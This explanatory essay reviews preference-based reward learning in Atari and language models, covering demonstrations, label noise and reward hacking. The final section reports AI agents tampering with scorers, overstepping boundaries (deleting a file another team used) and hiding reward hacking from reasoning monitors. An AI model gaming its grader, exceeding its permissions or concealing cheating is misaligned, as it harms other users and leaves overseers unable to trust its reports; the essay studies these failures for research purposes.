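Demonstrations help with this because the agent starts by roughly imitating the expert's route, so its early clips include some worth comparing. The demonstrations also stay in the agent's memory, where the reward model assigns them rewards. If the model has learned to reward picking up the key, the multi-step loss passes that value back along the expert's path, and the agent can learn that the first ladder is worth climbing.

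Ibarz and colleagues found that scores improved significantly with only 20 percent of the expert demonstrations, typically a single episode (about four minutes on average in Montezuma's Revenge). Half of the demonstrations gave scores similar to the full set.

Extra labels also became more useful once the agent had demonstrations. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, the games that depended most on demonstrations, improved with more feedback when demonstrations were available. *MAVRL* (2026) finds a related pattern in a simulated grid world. Demonstrations there determined the reward along the expert's paths but left it uncertain over large areas. Preferences covered more of the grid, though the learned reward could be too high in places that the agent merely passed through often. A model trained on both, along with other kinds of feedback, closely recovered the true reward.

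The gain in Qbert partly reflects how weak the 2018 agents were at this game without demonstrations. They scored 5,800 with 6,800 labels, while the 2017 agent, which used a different learning algorithm, had reached 13,000 with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations. The best 2018 setup scored 14,000, so demonstrations clearly helped the new algorithm but raised it only slightly above the old one. In Beamrider, the 2017 agent scored 10,000, more than twice as much as the best-equipped 2018 agents. The new algorithm did better in Enduro, where the score without demonstrations rose from 0 to 1,600.

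### When the expert is not very good

Enduro is also the only game where demonstrations clearly hurt performance. The expert averaged 641 points, which the trained agents beat in every condition. With 6,800 labels, agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and about 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. More labels raised the score only without demonstrations.

The algorithm has no way to stop imitating a poor demonstrator. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory permanently, and the margin loss keeps pushing the values of the expert's actions above those of all others, even after the agent has discovered better ones. Hester and colleagues saw the same problem when training on the true score, so the learned reward is not the cause. Their agents averaged 2,200 in Enduro without demonstrations and 1,930 with them.

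Breakout had a similar problem with automatic labels. Good players open a channel at the side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, but the expert never did this. Ranking the expert's clips above the agent's lowered the scores.

In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2018), two of the three reviewers questioned why demonstrations should stay in memory permanently if they might be poor. Ibarz and colleagues had tried gradually removing the margin loss during training. As hoped, this raised the score in Enduro, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as it was removed. The agents in those two games apparently still needed the expert's guidance late in training, and the researchers found no single setting that suited both kinds of game.

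### How close did the agents come to the true score?

The next table compares the best-equipped agents, which had demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and automatic labels, with DQfD agents trained on the true score. The expert's average score comes from the recorded demonstrations.

| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
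| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The gap was moderate in Beamrider and very large in Seaquest, where the agent scored only 4 percent of what it could have.

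This comparison is rough. The true-score figures match those of Hester and colleagues, who averaged four runs and reported the best stretch of 3 million steps, which favors the agent trained on the true score. The other agents' scores are averages over three runs after 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues also object that their agents had feedback on less than 1 percent of their experience. For a fair test, they argue, the agent trained on the true score should see it in only 1 percent of its steps, which would make it perform very badly. They didn't publish results for this. Someone deciding whether to write a reward function or collect labels would still want to know how the label-trained agent compares with one that has a complete reward, and the table gives a rough answer for these games.

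In Seaquest, much of the gap comes from how the researchers hid the goal. The agent never learned to surface for air. It received no signal when a game ended except a small penalty, which it could more than offset by using the time to shoot more enemies. Preferences made the problem worse because they don't record how much better one clip is than another. Clips worth 10 and 100 points are both just marked as better than a clip worth 9. The reward model therefore didn't learn how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

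The abstract describes the agents as "strictly superhuman" in two games, Pong and Enduro, meaning that they outscored one game tester, who was not good at either. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points and never scored above 0. In Enduro the tester's best score was 803. The agent's 85 points in Breakout also exceed the tester's best score of 79, though the paper doesn't count this game as superhuman. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the trick of playing behind the wall.

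The agents remained far behind the tester in games the tester played well. They earned 9 percent of the tester's average score in Montezuma's Revenge, 16 percent in Qbert and less than 1 percent in Seaquest. The results support the claim that preferences can let an agent outperform its demonstrator, but only in games where the demonstrator was fairly easy to beat.

### Did demonstrations save human time?

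Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. To compare results across games, they rescaled each game's scores so that random play counts as 0 and the best result in any setup as 1. With 3,400 labels, demonstrations and automatic labels, the lowest score across games was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The smaller number of labels saves four and a half hours of labeling per game, while recording the demonstrations adds 37 minutes on average.

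This accounting values an hour of the tester's time the same as an hour of a contractor's, and leaves out the time the tester spent learning the games. For Atari the difference is probably small. For a task that few people can perform, such as the backflip, the demonstrations might be the expensive part. As Leike and colleagues note, demonstrations also require the user to know roughly what the best behavior is. Using them therefore gives up part of reward modeling's advantage in return for better exploration.

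A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether people should spend their time recording more demonstrations instead of labeling clips. In the experiments, half of the recordings worked about as well as all of them, so a few more hours of similar play would probably have added little. More labels did help in the games that depended on demonstrations. But the researchers never compared a larger set of recordings with an equal amount of labeling time.

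It later became common to train on demonstrations first and then on preferences. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, call this the current standard approach and note that developers of language models often do the same. They also argue that it wastes information, because a system can forget what it learned from demonstrations during preference training. Their alternative trains the reward model on both throughout, and ranks demonstrations above everything the agent does, including its later behavior. In four simulated tasks, their method clearly beat a system that learned a reward from demonstrations and then adjusted it with preferences.

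However, their demonstrations came from agents already trained on the true reward. In Enduro, always ranking the expert above the agent would soon produce false labels. The automatic labels in the 2018 experiments were less likely to be false, because they ranked the expert only above the agent's earliest play.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar rule to language models that imitate one person's writing. The method uses fewer than ten writing samples and treats them as better than anything the model or its earlier versions produce. It needed about a tenth as many examples to adapt a model to an individual as ordinary comparisons did. The assumption is more reasonable here than in Enduro because the person's own writing defines the goal.

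### Ideas that failed

Ibarz and colleagues also list changes that didn't produce significant improvements. Several were meant to get more out of each label. The agent and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screens, so the researchers tried sharing weights between the two networks and copying weights from the agent to the reward model. Both made training unstable. Starting the reward model with layers from a network trained on photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. A technique for learning from unlabeled screens helped little and made training less stable. Giving the reward model the agent's action as an input didn't help either.

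The researchers had no more success with two newer forms of Q-learning, which estimate the distribution of possible future rewards instead of their average. They had hoped these would make the agent less sensitive to the scale of the learned reward, but could not get training to run stably. They also asked for labels on pairs in which both clips came from the expert, to show the reward model more of the game, but this made no difference.

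At one point, the black area that hid the score in the recorded demonstrations was accidentally placed slightly out of line with the one in the agent's own view. In the games that depended on demonstrations, this reduced the agent's score to zero. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the network apparently no longer treated the expert's screens and its own as the same situations. Attempts to make the network more robust by adding noise and stronger penalties on its weights significantly hurt performance.

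Aytar and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had identified this dependence on matching images as a limitation of DQfD a few months earlier. They trained a network to give similar descriptions to similar moments in different YouTube videos of a game, despite differences in color, size and cropping. They then placed checkpoints every 16 frames in a single video and rewarded their agent each time its screen came close enough to the next one. Without any game score or preference labels, the agent averaged 37,232 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 98,212 in Private Eye, compared with 3,000 and 52,000 for the agents that had both demonstrations and preferences.

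## How did human labels differ from labels computed from the score?

The agents described so far learned mostly from synthetic labels, which always agree with the score. People sometimes misjudge clips or want something other than a high score, so both Atari teams also trained agents on labels from contractors.

### Results with contractors

In 2017, the contractors' 5,500 labels per game often worked only as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. For the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, judged inconsistently with one another on the same run, and worked at irregular times. If many labels arrive at once, they all cover similar play, and the reward model learns little about the rest. The hopping robot's training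 progressed unevenly because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

Human labels failed in Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. They clearly beat synthetic labels on the four-legged "ant" robot. In Enduro, training on human labels even beat ordinary training on the real score, because the labelers rewarded the agent for merely gaining on a car.

In the 2018 experiments, where the agents also had demonstrations, human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as good in the other five games. In Pong, a small number of synthetic labels was enough, while agents trained on human labels improved significantly with more labels.

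By 2018, human labels no longer had an advantage over synthetic labels in Enduro. The 2018 agents used a form of Q-learning, which could learn to pass cars from synthetic labels alone. The 2017 agents trained on human labels had only reached about the level of a Q-learning agent trained on the real score. The contractors' encouragement had mainly made up for the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration.

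All these comparisons are rough because the 2018 paper, like the 2017 one, has only one run with human labels per game. In a game as variable as Breakout, part of the difference may be luck.

### Finding the fault

Ibarz and colleagues name two causes of bad play that arise only with human labels. The person may make mistakes in labeling, or may want something other than points. They also name two causes that can arise with either kind of label, which are a reward model that does not fit the labels and an agent that fails to earn the available reward.

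The researchers first checked how well the model fit the synthetic labels. Each tie adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, however good the model is, so if 60 percent of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.42. The loss came fairly close to this minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but was 50 to 100 percent above the minimum in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest.

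A reward model can fit the labels poorly and still train a good agent. The fit appeared worst in Enduro, with a loss more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the program then labels the higher-scoring clip as better. The model didn't learn these tiny distinctions, but it learned to recognize crashes and other events that change the score a lot, which was enough to teach the agent to drive well.

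Next, the researchers stopped training an agent and its reward model, let the agent play, and plotted the learned reward against the true score. Perfect agreement would put all the points on a straight line. They made one plot for stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and another for stretches of 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute.

These plots help to separate the four causes:

- If the points lie near a line but the agent scores badly, the agent is at fault.
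- If they are scattered even with synthetic labels, the reward model has failed to learn the score.
- If they lie near a line with synthetic labels but not with human ones, the network is able to learn this game's reward, so the trouble is in the labels.

The plots can't separate the last two causes, mistakes and different aims, so the researchers added mistakes to synthetic labels to see how much damage mistakes did on their own.

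Comparing the model's reward with the score over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps reveals different errors. If the model gives its reward a second too early, the reward and the points can fall into different 25-step stretches, so they disagree in both. Over 1,000 steps, such errors mostly cancel out. In Qbert, the model trained on human labels did not distinguish between the agent coloring one tile and two within a clip, while the model trained on synthetic labels did. This hardly mattered over 1,000 steps, where both models agreed well with the score. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Enduro, both models agreed well with the score, especially over 1,000 steps.

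In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from people did not match the score. These are also the three games in which agents with human labels did clearly worse, so the plots suggest that the labels were the cause.

However, the comparison gives the synthetic labels an advantage. The researchers plotted the best synthetic run of each game against the only human run. The synthetic runs also had automatic labels from the demonstrations, which the human runs lacked. Automatic labels raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, so they may explain part of the gap in that game.

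### What the labelers wanted instead

In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalized dying, and the trained agent became passive. The penalty seems sensible because a dead character can't reach the key, but the path to the key leads past an enemy. If the learned penalty for dying outweighs the learned value of reaching a distant key, the agent's safest choice is to stand still.

In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. When a player misses the ball in Breakout, the game serves a new one, which may be easier to hit. So the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by missing a difficult ball and hitting the next one.

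The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the contractors' preference for hits. The 2017 guide for Breakout told contractors to look for the paddle hitting the ball, and listed this ahead of breaking blocks. The 2018 contractors were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip, as in 2017, and may have used the same guide. In Pong, the guide mentioned only getting the ball past a paddle, so the contractors probably came to prefer hits on their own. Many 1.7-second clips must end before anyone scores, so a hit may be the best event in them.

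Ibarz and colleagues thought human labels might work better than labels computed from the score in games that are hard to explore, because a person can reward a promising attempt long before it earns points. The labels show that the annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But this preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating useless behavior. For example, if the model rewards walking toward a ladder, the agent may get more reward by walking up to it repeatedly than by climbing it.

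### How much did mistakes matter?

Ibarz and colleagues report that contractors mislabeled 5 to 10 percent of the pairs. The reward model treats 10 percent of answers as random, but half of those would be right by chance, so it allows for an error rate of only 5 percent, the low end of that range.

The researchers measured the effect of labeling mistakes by having the program give wrong answers at various rates. The agents otherwise had the same setup as those with human labels. At the contractors' error rate, the mistakes had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Most pairs of clips in that game contain no points, so the model has few informative labels, and errors in those labels probably do more harm.

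Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge, but probably not much of the poor results in Breakout and Pong, where the labelers' different aims are the likelier cause. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified mistakes, though. A label that contradicts the score may be a mistake or deliberate, like the penalty for dying.

People's mistakes are also unlikely to be random, since some clips are harder to judge than others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers whose errors depended on the clips. For example, some erred mostly when the clips were similar, and others when the reward model was unsure about the pair. They then trained three simulated robots with a method designed to filter out random errors. When 10 percent of labels were wrong, errors that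 depended on the clips led to worse performance than random ones 83 percent of the time.

Some patterns of error are fairly harmless, however. Li and colleagues also used a small AI model that interprets images to label a pole-balancing task. It got 46 percent of the labels wrong, barely better than guessing, but the agent still learned to balance the pole. Most of the errors concerned nearly identical images, where the choice hardly matters. When the same share of errors was random, the agent failed completely. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm errors will do, and the damage from contractors' errors in 2018 may have been larger or smaller than the noise experiments suggest.

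These errors were simulated or came from an AI model, but there is evidence that people make systematic errors too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ratings in two language-model datasets. In one, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests.

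That study can't show which judgments were right, because harm has no hidden score to check them against. It also concerns ratings, which people find harder to give consistently than comparisons. But it shows why averaging over more raters may not remove their errors.

### Comparisons convey order but not size

Even perfect labels don't show how much better one clip is than another, a limitation that hurt the agents in Seaquest. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100.

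In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better clip more often when the difference in learned reward is larger. They choose it 73 percent of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95 percent if they differ by 3. But a program that labels clips by score always picks the higher-scoring one, whether the scores are 11 and 10 or 100 and 10, so its choices don't show how large the difference is.

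Ibarz and colleagues note that the model can still learn the sizes of reward differences indirectly, if the labeled pairs happen to be linked by intermediate rewards. Suppose other labels rank a clip worth 50 above the one worth 11 and below the one worth 100. The model then has to fit several gaps between 10 and 100 but only one between 10 and 11, which raises its predicted reward for the best clip. Without such links, the labels provide little evidence that 100 is much better than 11. In a related theoretical result, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that how efficiently a model learns from comparisons depends partly on how well they connect the things being compared.

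People could in principle provide more information than the program about the size of the difference between two options, because they find some choices easier than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a person takes to answer, since a quick answer often indicates a strong preference. Some people answer faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the standard method's performance with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. Real response times are noisier, and neither Atari team used them.

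### Do people shape rewards well or badly?

Giving an agent extra reward for progress toward a goal is called *reward shaping*. The 2017 results suggest that people do this helpfully without being asked, as in Enduro. The 2018 paper, however, cites earlier work to argue that people are bad at shaping, and recommends demonstrations as a more reliable guide to exploration.

The success with the ant robot is weaker evidence of people's natural ability than it seems, because the researchers had found a good way to shape the reward and the contractors applied it. The researchers had told them to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and only then at how fast it moved to the right. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less.

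*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the earlier work cited in 2018, describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, rating each step from −50 to 50. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or very well in the first two rounds, and always fairly well in the third. People rated the same first step in the third round +10 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18 if fairly well, and −11 if very well.

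If an algorithm treats these ratings as rewards, the same step is good on one day and bad on another. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it sensible to teach by praising an improvement and later demanding more, and they propose an algorithm that interprets feedback as a comment on the agent's current behavior. Comparing clips should avoid some of this trouble, because both clips usually come from about the same stage of training and the labeler doesn't have to decide what counts as zero.

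A theoretical result helps to explain why shaping worked in some games and backfired in others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people judge clips by regret instead of summed reward. The reward model then learns to give the best action in every situation a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. This reward is very helpful because it immediately indicates whether an action was right and leaves the best overall behavior unchanged.

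Real models only approximate this ideal. Knox and colleagues find that the harm from errors depends on loops, meaning behavior that ends where it began. If a loop earns positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. Their experiments used small artificial tasks and simulated preferences, but the Atari failures fit this description. Dropping the ball to get an easier one is a loop, and so are the repetitive behaviors in the reward pits. In Enduro, contractors were told that being passed was bad, so an agent that fell back to catch up again would probably have lost as much reward as it gained.

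On this view, people can shape rewards well if they penalize lost progress as consistently as they reward gains. Someone who sees only two short clips at a time can't easily check whether they are doing so.

Better instructions may help, but they are hard to get right. In the experiments of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, some people learned to compare paths through a delivery game by total reward, and others by regret. Both groups followed their rule more closely than untrained people did. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but training in total reward led to comparatively poor ones. When people had to apply their training to a new game, only the total-reward group still followed its rule more closely than untrained people did.

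## When did agents exploit the learned reward?

Contractors' labels sometimes taught agents a different goal from the game's score. Even with synthetic labels, agents engaged in *reward hacking*, earning a high reward from the reward model with behavior that people did not want.

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that were followed by a high reward, even if the reward was an error, so reward hacking doesn't require intent to cheat.

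### How training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model is accurate mainly for behavior that resembles the clips it was trained on. At the start of an Atari run, those clips show a beginner's play. As the agent changes, it reaches new situations, and the model rewards some of them too highly and others too little.

Training searches for behavior with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find behavior whose reward the model overestimates. If the agent chose its behavior at random, the model's overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out.

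Suppose one way to play is good, with a true value of 10, and the model correctly rates it at 10. Another 1,000 ways to play are useless, with a true value of 0, and nobody has labeled any of them. The model's ratings for these have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. Their average is close to 0, so the model would look fine in a random spot check. But about six of the 1,000 will have ratings above 10, and the highest will typically be around 13. An agent that searches thoroughly will settle on that useless behavior.

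If the agent could find only ten useless behaviors, the highest rating among them would typically be about 6, and the agent would choose the good behavior. So an agent that explores more widely needs a more accurate reward model.

### An endless rally in Pong

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents using a reward model that received labels only on play from the start of training. It received 5,500 synthetic labels, the same number as in their other tests of the method's parts, but the agents performed poorly.

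In Pong, for example, an untrained agent that moves at random misses most balls, so its clips show many lost points and very few won ones. The reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting the ball past the opponent is good.

With such a reward, the agent does best by returning every ball and gains nothing from trying to score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An endless rally scores 0 points, which is better than a beginner's 21-to-0 loss, but the 2017 agent that received labels throughout training scored about 20.

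Every label in this experiment was correct, but the labels covered only part of the goal. The reward model failed when the agent moved to a style of play where the missing part mattered. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the agent learns, not just beforehand.

The rally is also hard to recognize from a short clip. Any 1.7 seconds of it show a competent player returning the ball, and a program that counts points would rate two such clips equal. Online labels help less directly, and only if the agent happens to score at least occasionally. A clip of it scoring will beat a clip of ordinary rallying, so the reward model can learn the missing part of the goal.

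### Freezing a well-trained reward model

The reward model in the 2017 test had been trained only on early play. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues instead froze reward models that had been trained on labels from a whole run. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the beginning and the original had started with a rough one that kept changing. Ibarz and colleagues took this as a sign that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

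In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The researchers published one training run for each game, and in all three the reward from the model rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The agent had found behavior to which the model gave too much reward, and more training made it better at exploiting the error.

These runs seemed to be going well judging by the learned reward alone, but the researchers could tell from the hidden score that they were not.

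A reward model can look accurate when checked and still be exploited by a new agent, as happened in Hero. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted Hero's learned reward against the true score, the two agreed well over stretches of 1,000 steps. But the play in those plots came from the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, so the agreement did not mean the model would be accurate for a new agent that behaved differently. Private Eye's reward model was also exploited, even though the agent trained alongside it had outscored one trained on the true score.

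### Why these three games?

Ibarz and colleagues point to the timing of the learned rewards, which matched the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. In some games, an agent can exploit rewards that come slightly too early or too late.

Suppose the reward model rewards the agent for getting close to the key in Montezuma's Revenge rather than for picking it up. This does no harm if the agent always goes on to take the key, since the total reward is still correct. But another agent could step toward the key, back away and repeat, collecting the reward each time. The researchers published videos of the real exploits but did not describe them in the paper, so it is unclear how many worked this way.

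The three games are also the hard-to-explore ones added in 2018. Informative labels are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Most of these labels probably came from situations near the expert's route, because the original agent had the expert's recordings to follow. The model's rewards are therefore little more than guesses in large parts of both games.

### How new labels close loopholes

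The original agent trained on a less accurate reward model for most of its run, yet it did not end up exploiting that model. Ibarz and colleagues explain that labels collected during training repair loopholes as the agent finds them. Once an exploit makes up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appears in the clips being compared. Those clips lose, and the reward model learns to rate the exploit lower. The researchers compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it, because the agent finds examples that fool the reward model.

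This repair takes longer when the exploit is rarer. Late in a run with the full label budget, the program labeled about five pairs of randomly chosen clips after each round of 100,000 steps. If an exploit takes up 10 percent of the agent's time, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of those ten clips shows it. If it takes up 1 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and the exploit typically takes around ten rounds to appear in a clip. At 0.1 percent, it would take around 100 rounds, or a fifth of the run.

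Once an exploit appears in a label, the reward model can learn from it quickly. The model trained on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs after each round, so even at the end of a run it saw each label more than a dozen times per round on average. Random sampling therefore works well against frequent exploits, but it is likely to miss rare ones. This hardly matters in Atari, where a rare exploit has little effect on the score, but it would matter much more for a robot that did something dangerous once in a thousand attempts.

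The new labels may not fully explain the difference, however. The reward model also kept training after every round, so its errors kept changing, and an exploit that worked in one round might have failed in the next. The agent with the frozen model faced the same errors for 50 million steps. The researchers did not report a test that could separate these explanations, such as training a new agent while the reward model kept training on its old labels.

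Even with online labels, agents sometimes exploited the learned reward for a while. Ibarz and colleagues saw cases where the agent's true score dropped as its learned reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong, and then recovered. In a game, a temporary drop only wastes training time. But in a task with no true score to check, nobody would know whether training had stopped during a drop.

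### Does online feedback prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. Their comparison supports using online labels over a frozen model in the three games where the frozen model failed, but the broader conclusion is less well supported, even for Atari.

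One reason is that a program usually did the labeling instead of a person. It labeled clips immediately after each round, and its labels were always correct except in the experiments with deliberate errors. Real people labeled clips about once every 12 rounds. Between labeling sessions, the agent could take 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of play at normal speed, with no new labels. The runs with human labels were therefore partway between online training and training with a frozen reward model.

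The conclusion also depends on what counts as reward hacking. In Pong and Breakout, online human labels gave the agent a reason to miss a difficult ball and hit an easier one. By the usual definition this is reward hacking, because the labelers surely didn't want the agent to miss balls on purpose. Ibarz and colleagues instead treat it as a mismatch between the labelers' goal and the game's score. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the problem, because the labels taught the reward model to overvalue hits.

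Exploits are also relatively easy to catch in Atari, because nearly everything that matters happens on the screen and someone who has played for a few minutes can follow it. Online feedback can correct an exploit only if the labeler recognizes it as bad. New labels will reinforce behavior that looks good in the clip but turns out badly later. The nine games don't test how often this would happen in tasks with delayed or hidden consequences.

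The 2018 agenda, published the same month as the Atari paper, is more cautious. It cites both sets of Atari experiments as evidence that agents can avoid exploiting a learned reward in practice, but calls the question of whether they can do so in general "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In principle, a better reward model removes the loopholes, but it is less clear whether people can find and fix enough of them.

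Part of the difficulty is that an exploit can look like a clever solution. The agenda cites move 37, a surprising but good move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. A reward model that penalized everything unfamiliar would discourage such moves, but one that rewarded unfamiliar behavior too readily would leave loopholes.

Online feedback can only respond to what the agent has already done, so the agenda also proposes judging hypothetical behavior in advance and training other agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, so that people can label what they find. The Atari experiments tested neither idea.

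The agenda distinguishes exploiting errors in the reward model, as the Atari agents did, from interfering with the system that computes the reward. A more accurate reward model would not prevent an agent from interfering, for example by changing the stored reward directly. The known examples of such interference in 2018 were somewhat contrived, such as a Super Mario game that lets players run their own code from inside it.

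### Overoptimization in language models

Language model researchers usually call the same problem *reward model overoptimization*. In the simplest form of RLHF, people compare answers once, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model then trains on the fixed reward model. This setup is much like the frozen one in Atari, and DeepMind also used a fixed reward model for its simulated house in 2022.

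Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem systematically in 2022. Language has no game score, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute. It labeled answers in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained a language model to maximize the smaller model's reward. As training went on, the smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold model's reward rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

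Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a similar setup to test whether repeated labeling solves this problem. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer to each. The researchers trained a new reward model on the results, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

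To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of

ln [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the trained model produces answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the language model near its starting point, where the reward model is more accurate. Wolf and colleagues used a very small multiple, 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 cost the model only 0.02 units of reward.

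In the first round, the gold model's reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 and became negative. When the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each round, the reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. But some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

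Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best, but they also had more data, with as many as 4,000 labeled instructions instead of 1,000. Their results therefore don't show that new labels are better than old ones. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 also avoided the collapse. They had no more data than the first model, but their labels covered answers from a more recent language model. This supports the conclusion from Pong that when labels are collected matters as well as how many there are.

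Wolf and colleagues also found that the average reward from the trained reward model came closer to the gold model's as the rounds progressed. But across the full range of rewards, the disagreement between the two models grew again once the language model had moved far from its starting point. This disagreement grew fastest in the first round but appeared in all four. A reward model can therefore look accurate on average and still be wrong about the unusual answers that training steers the language model toward.

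Recovering from overoptimization was harder than in Atari. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, overoptimization in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The model's answers had become less varied, so further training had fewer different answers to learn from. Restarting from the original model avoided this but lost earlier progress. Blending the old and new models helped on average, but the runs with the worst overoptimization still did not recover.

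The Atari agents recovered from their temporary drops without restarting. The most likely reason is that their reward model changed after each of 500 short rounds, compared with four long ones for the language model, so an agent had less time to exploit the reward model's errors between updates. The Atari agents also pressed a random button 1 percent of the time, which kept their behavior somewhat varied and may also have helped. Neither set of experiments tested these explanations.

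The language experiments show that a few rounds of new labels can greatly reduce overoptimization, at least at a small scale, but not eliminate it. The language model had only 410 million parameters, the reward models were even smaller, and another AI model did all the labeling. The experiments therefore don't show how real people's labels would work with a model that is much better at finding errors.

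### Models that exploit their graders today

Current language models also exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The score often comes from a program rather than a reward model trained on human judgments, but agents can exploit handwritten rewards too, as Ibarz and colleagues noted in 2018.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on a test in which the AI safety company Gray Swan put models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Hacks included an agent crossing boundaries it should have respected, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and tampering with the scorer. The 2018 agenda had only contrived examples of such tampering. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

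OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The large difference suggests that high rates of reward hacking are avoidable. But the test covers only finished models, so it doesn't show which training methods caused the difference or how often the models exploited their graders during training.

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this written reasoning affected the model's reward (results quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned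 rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

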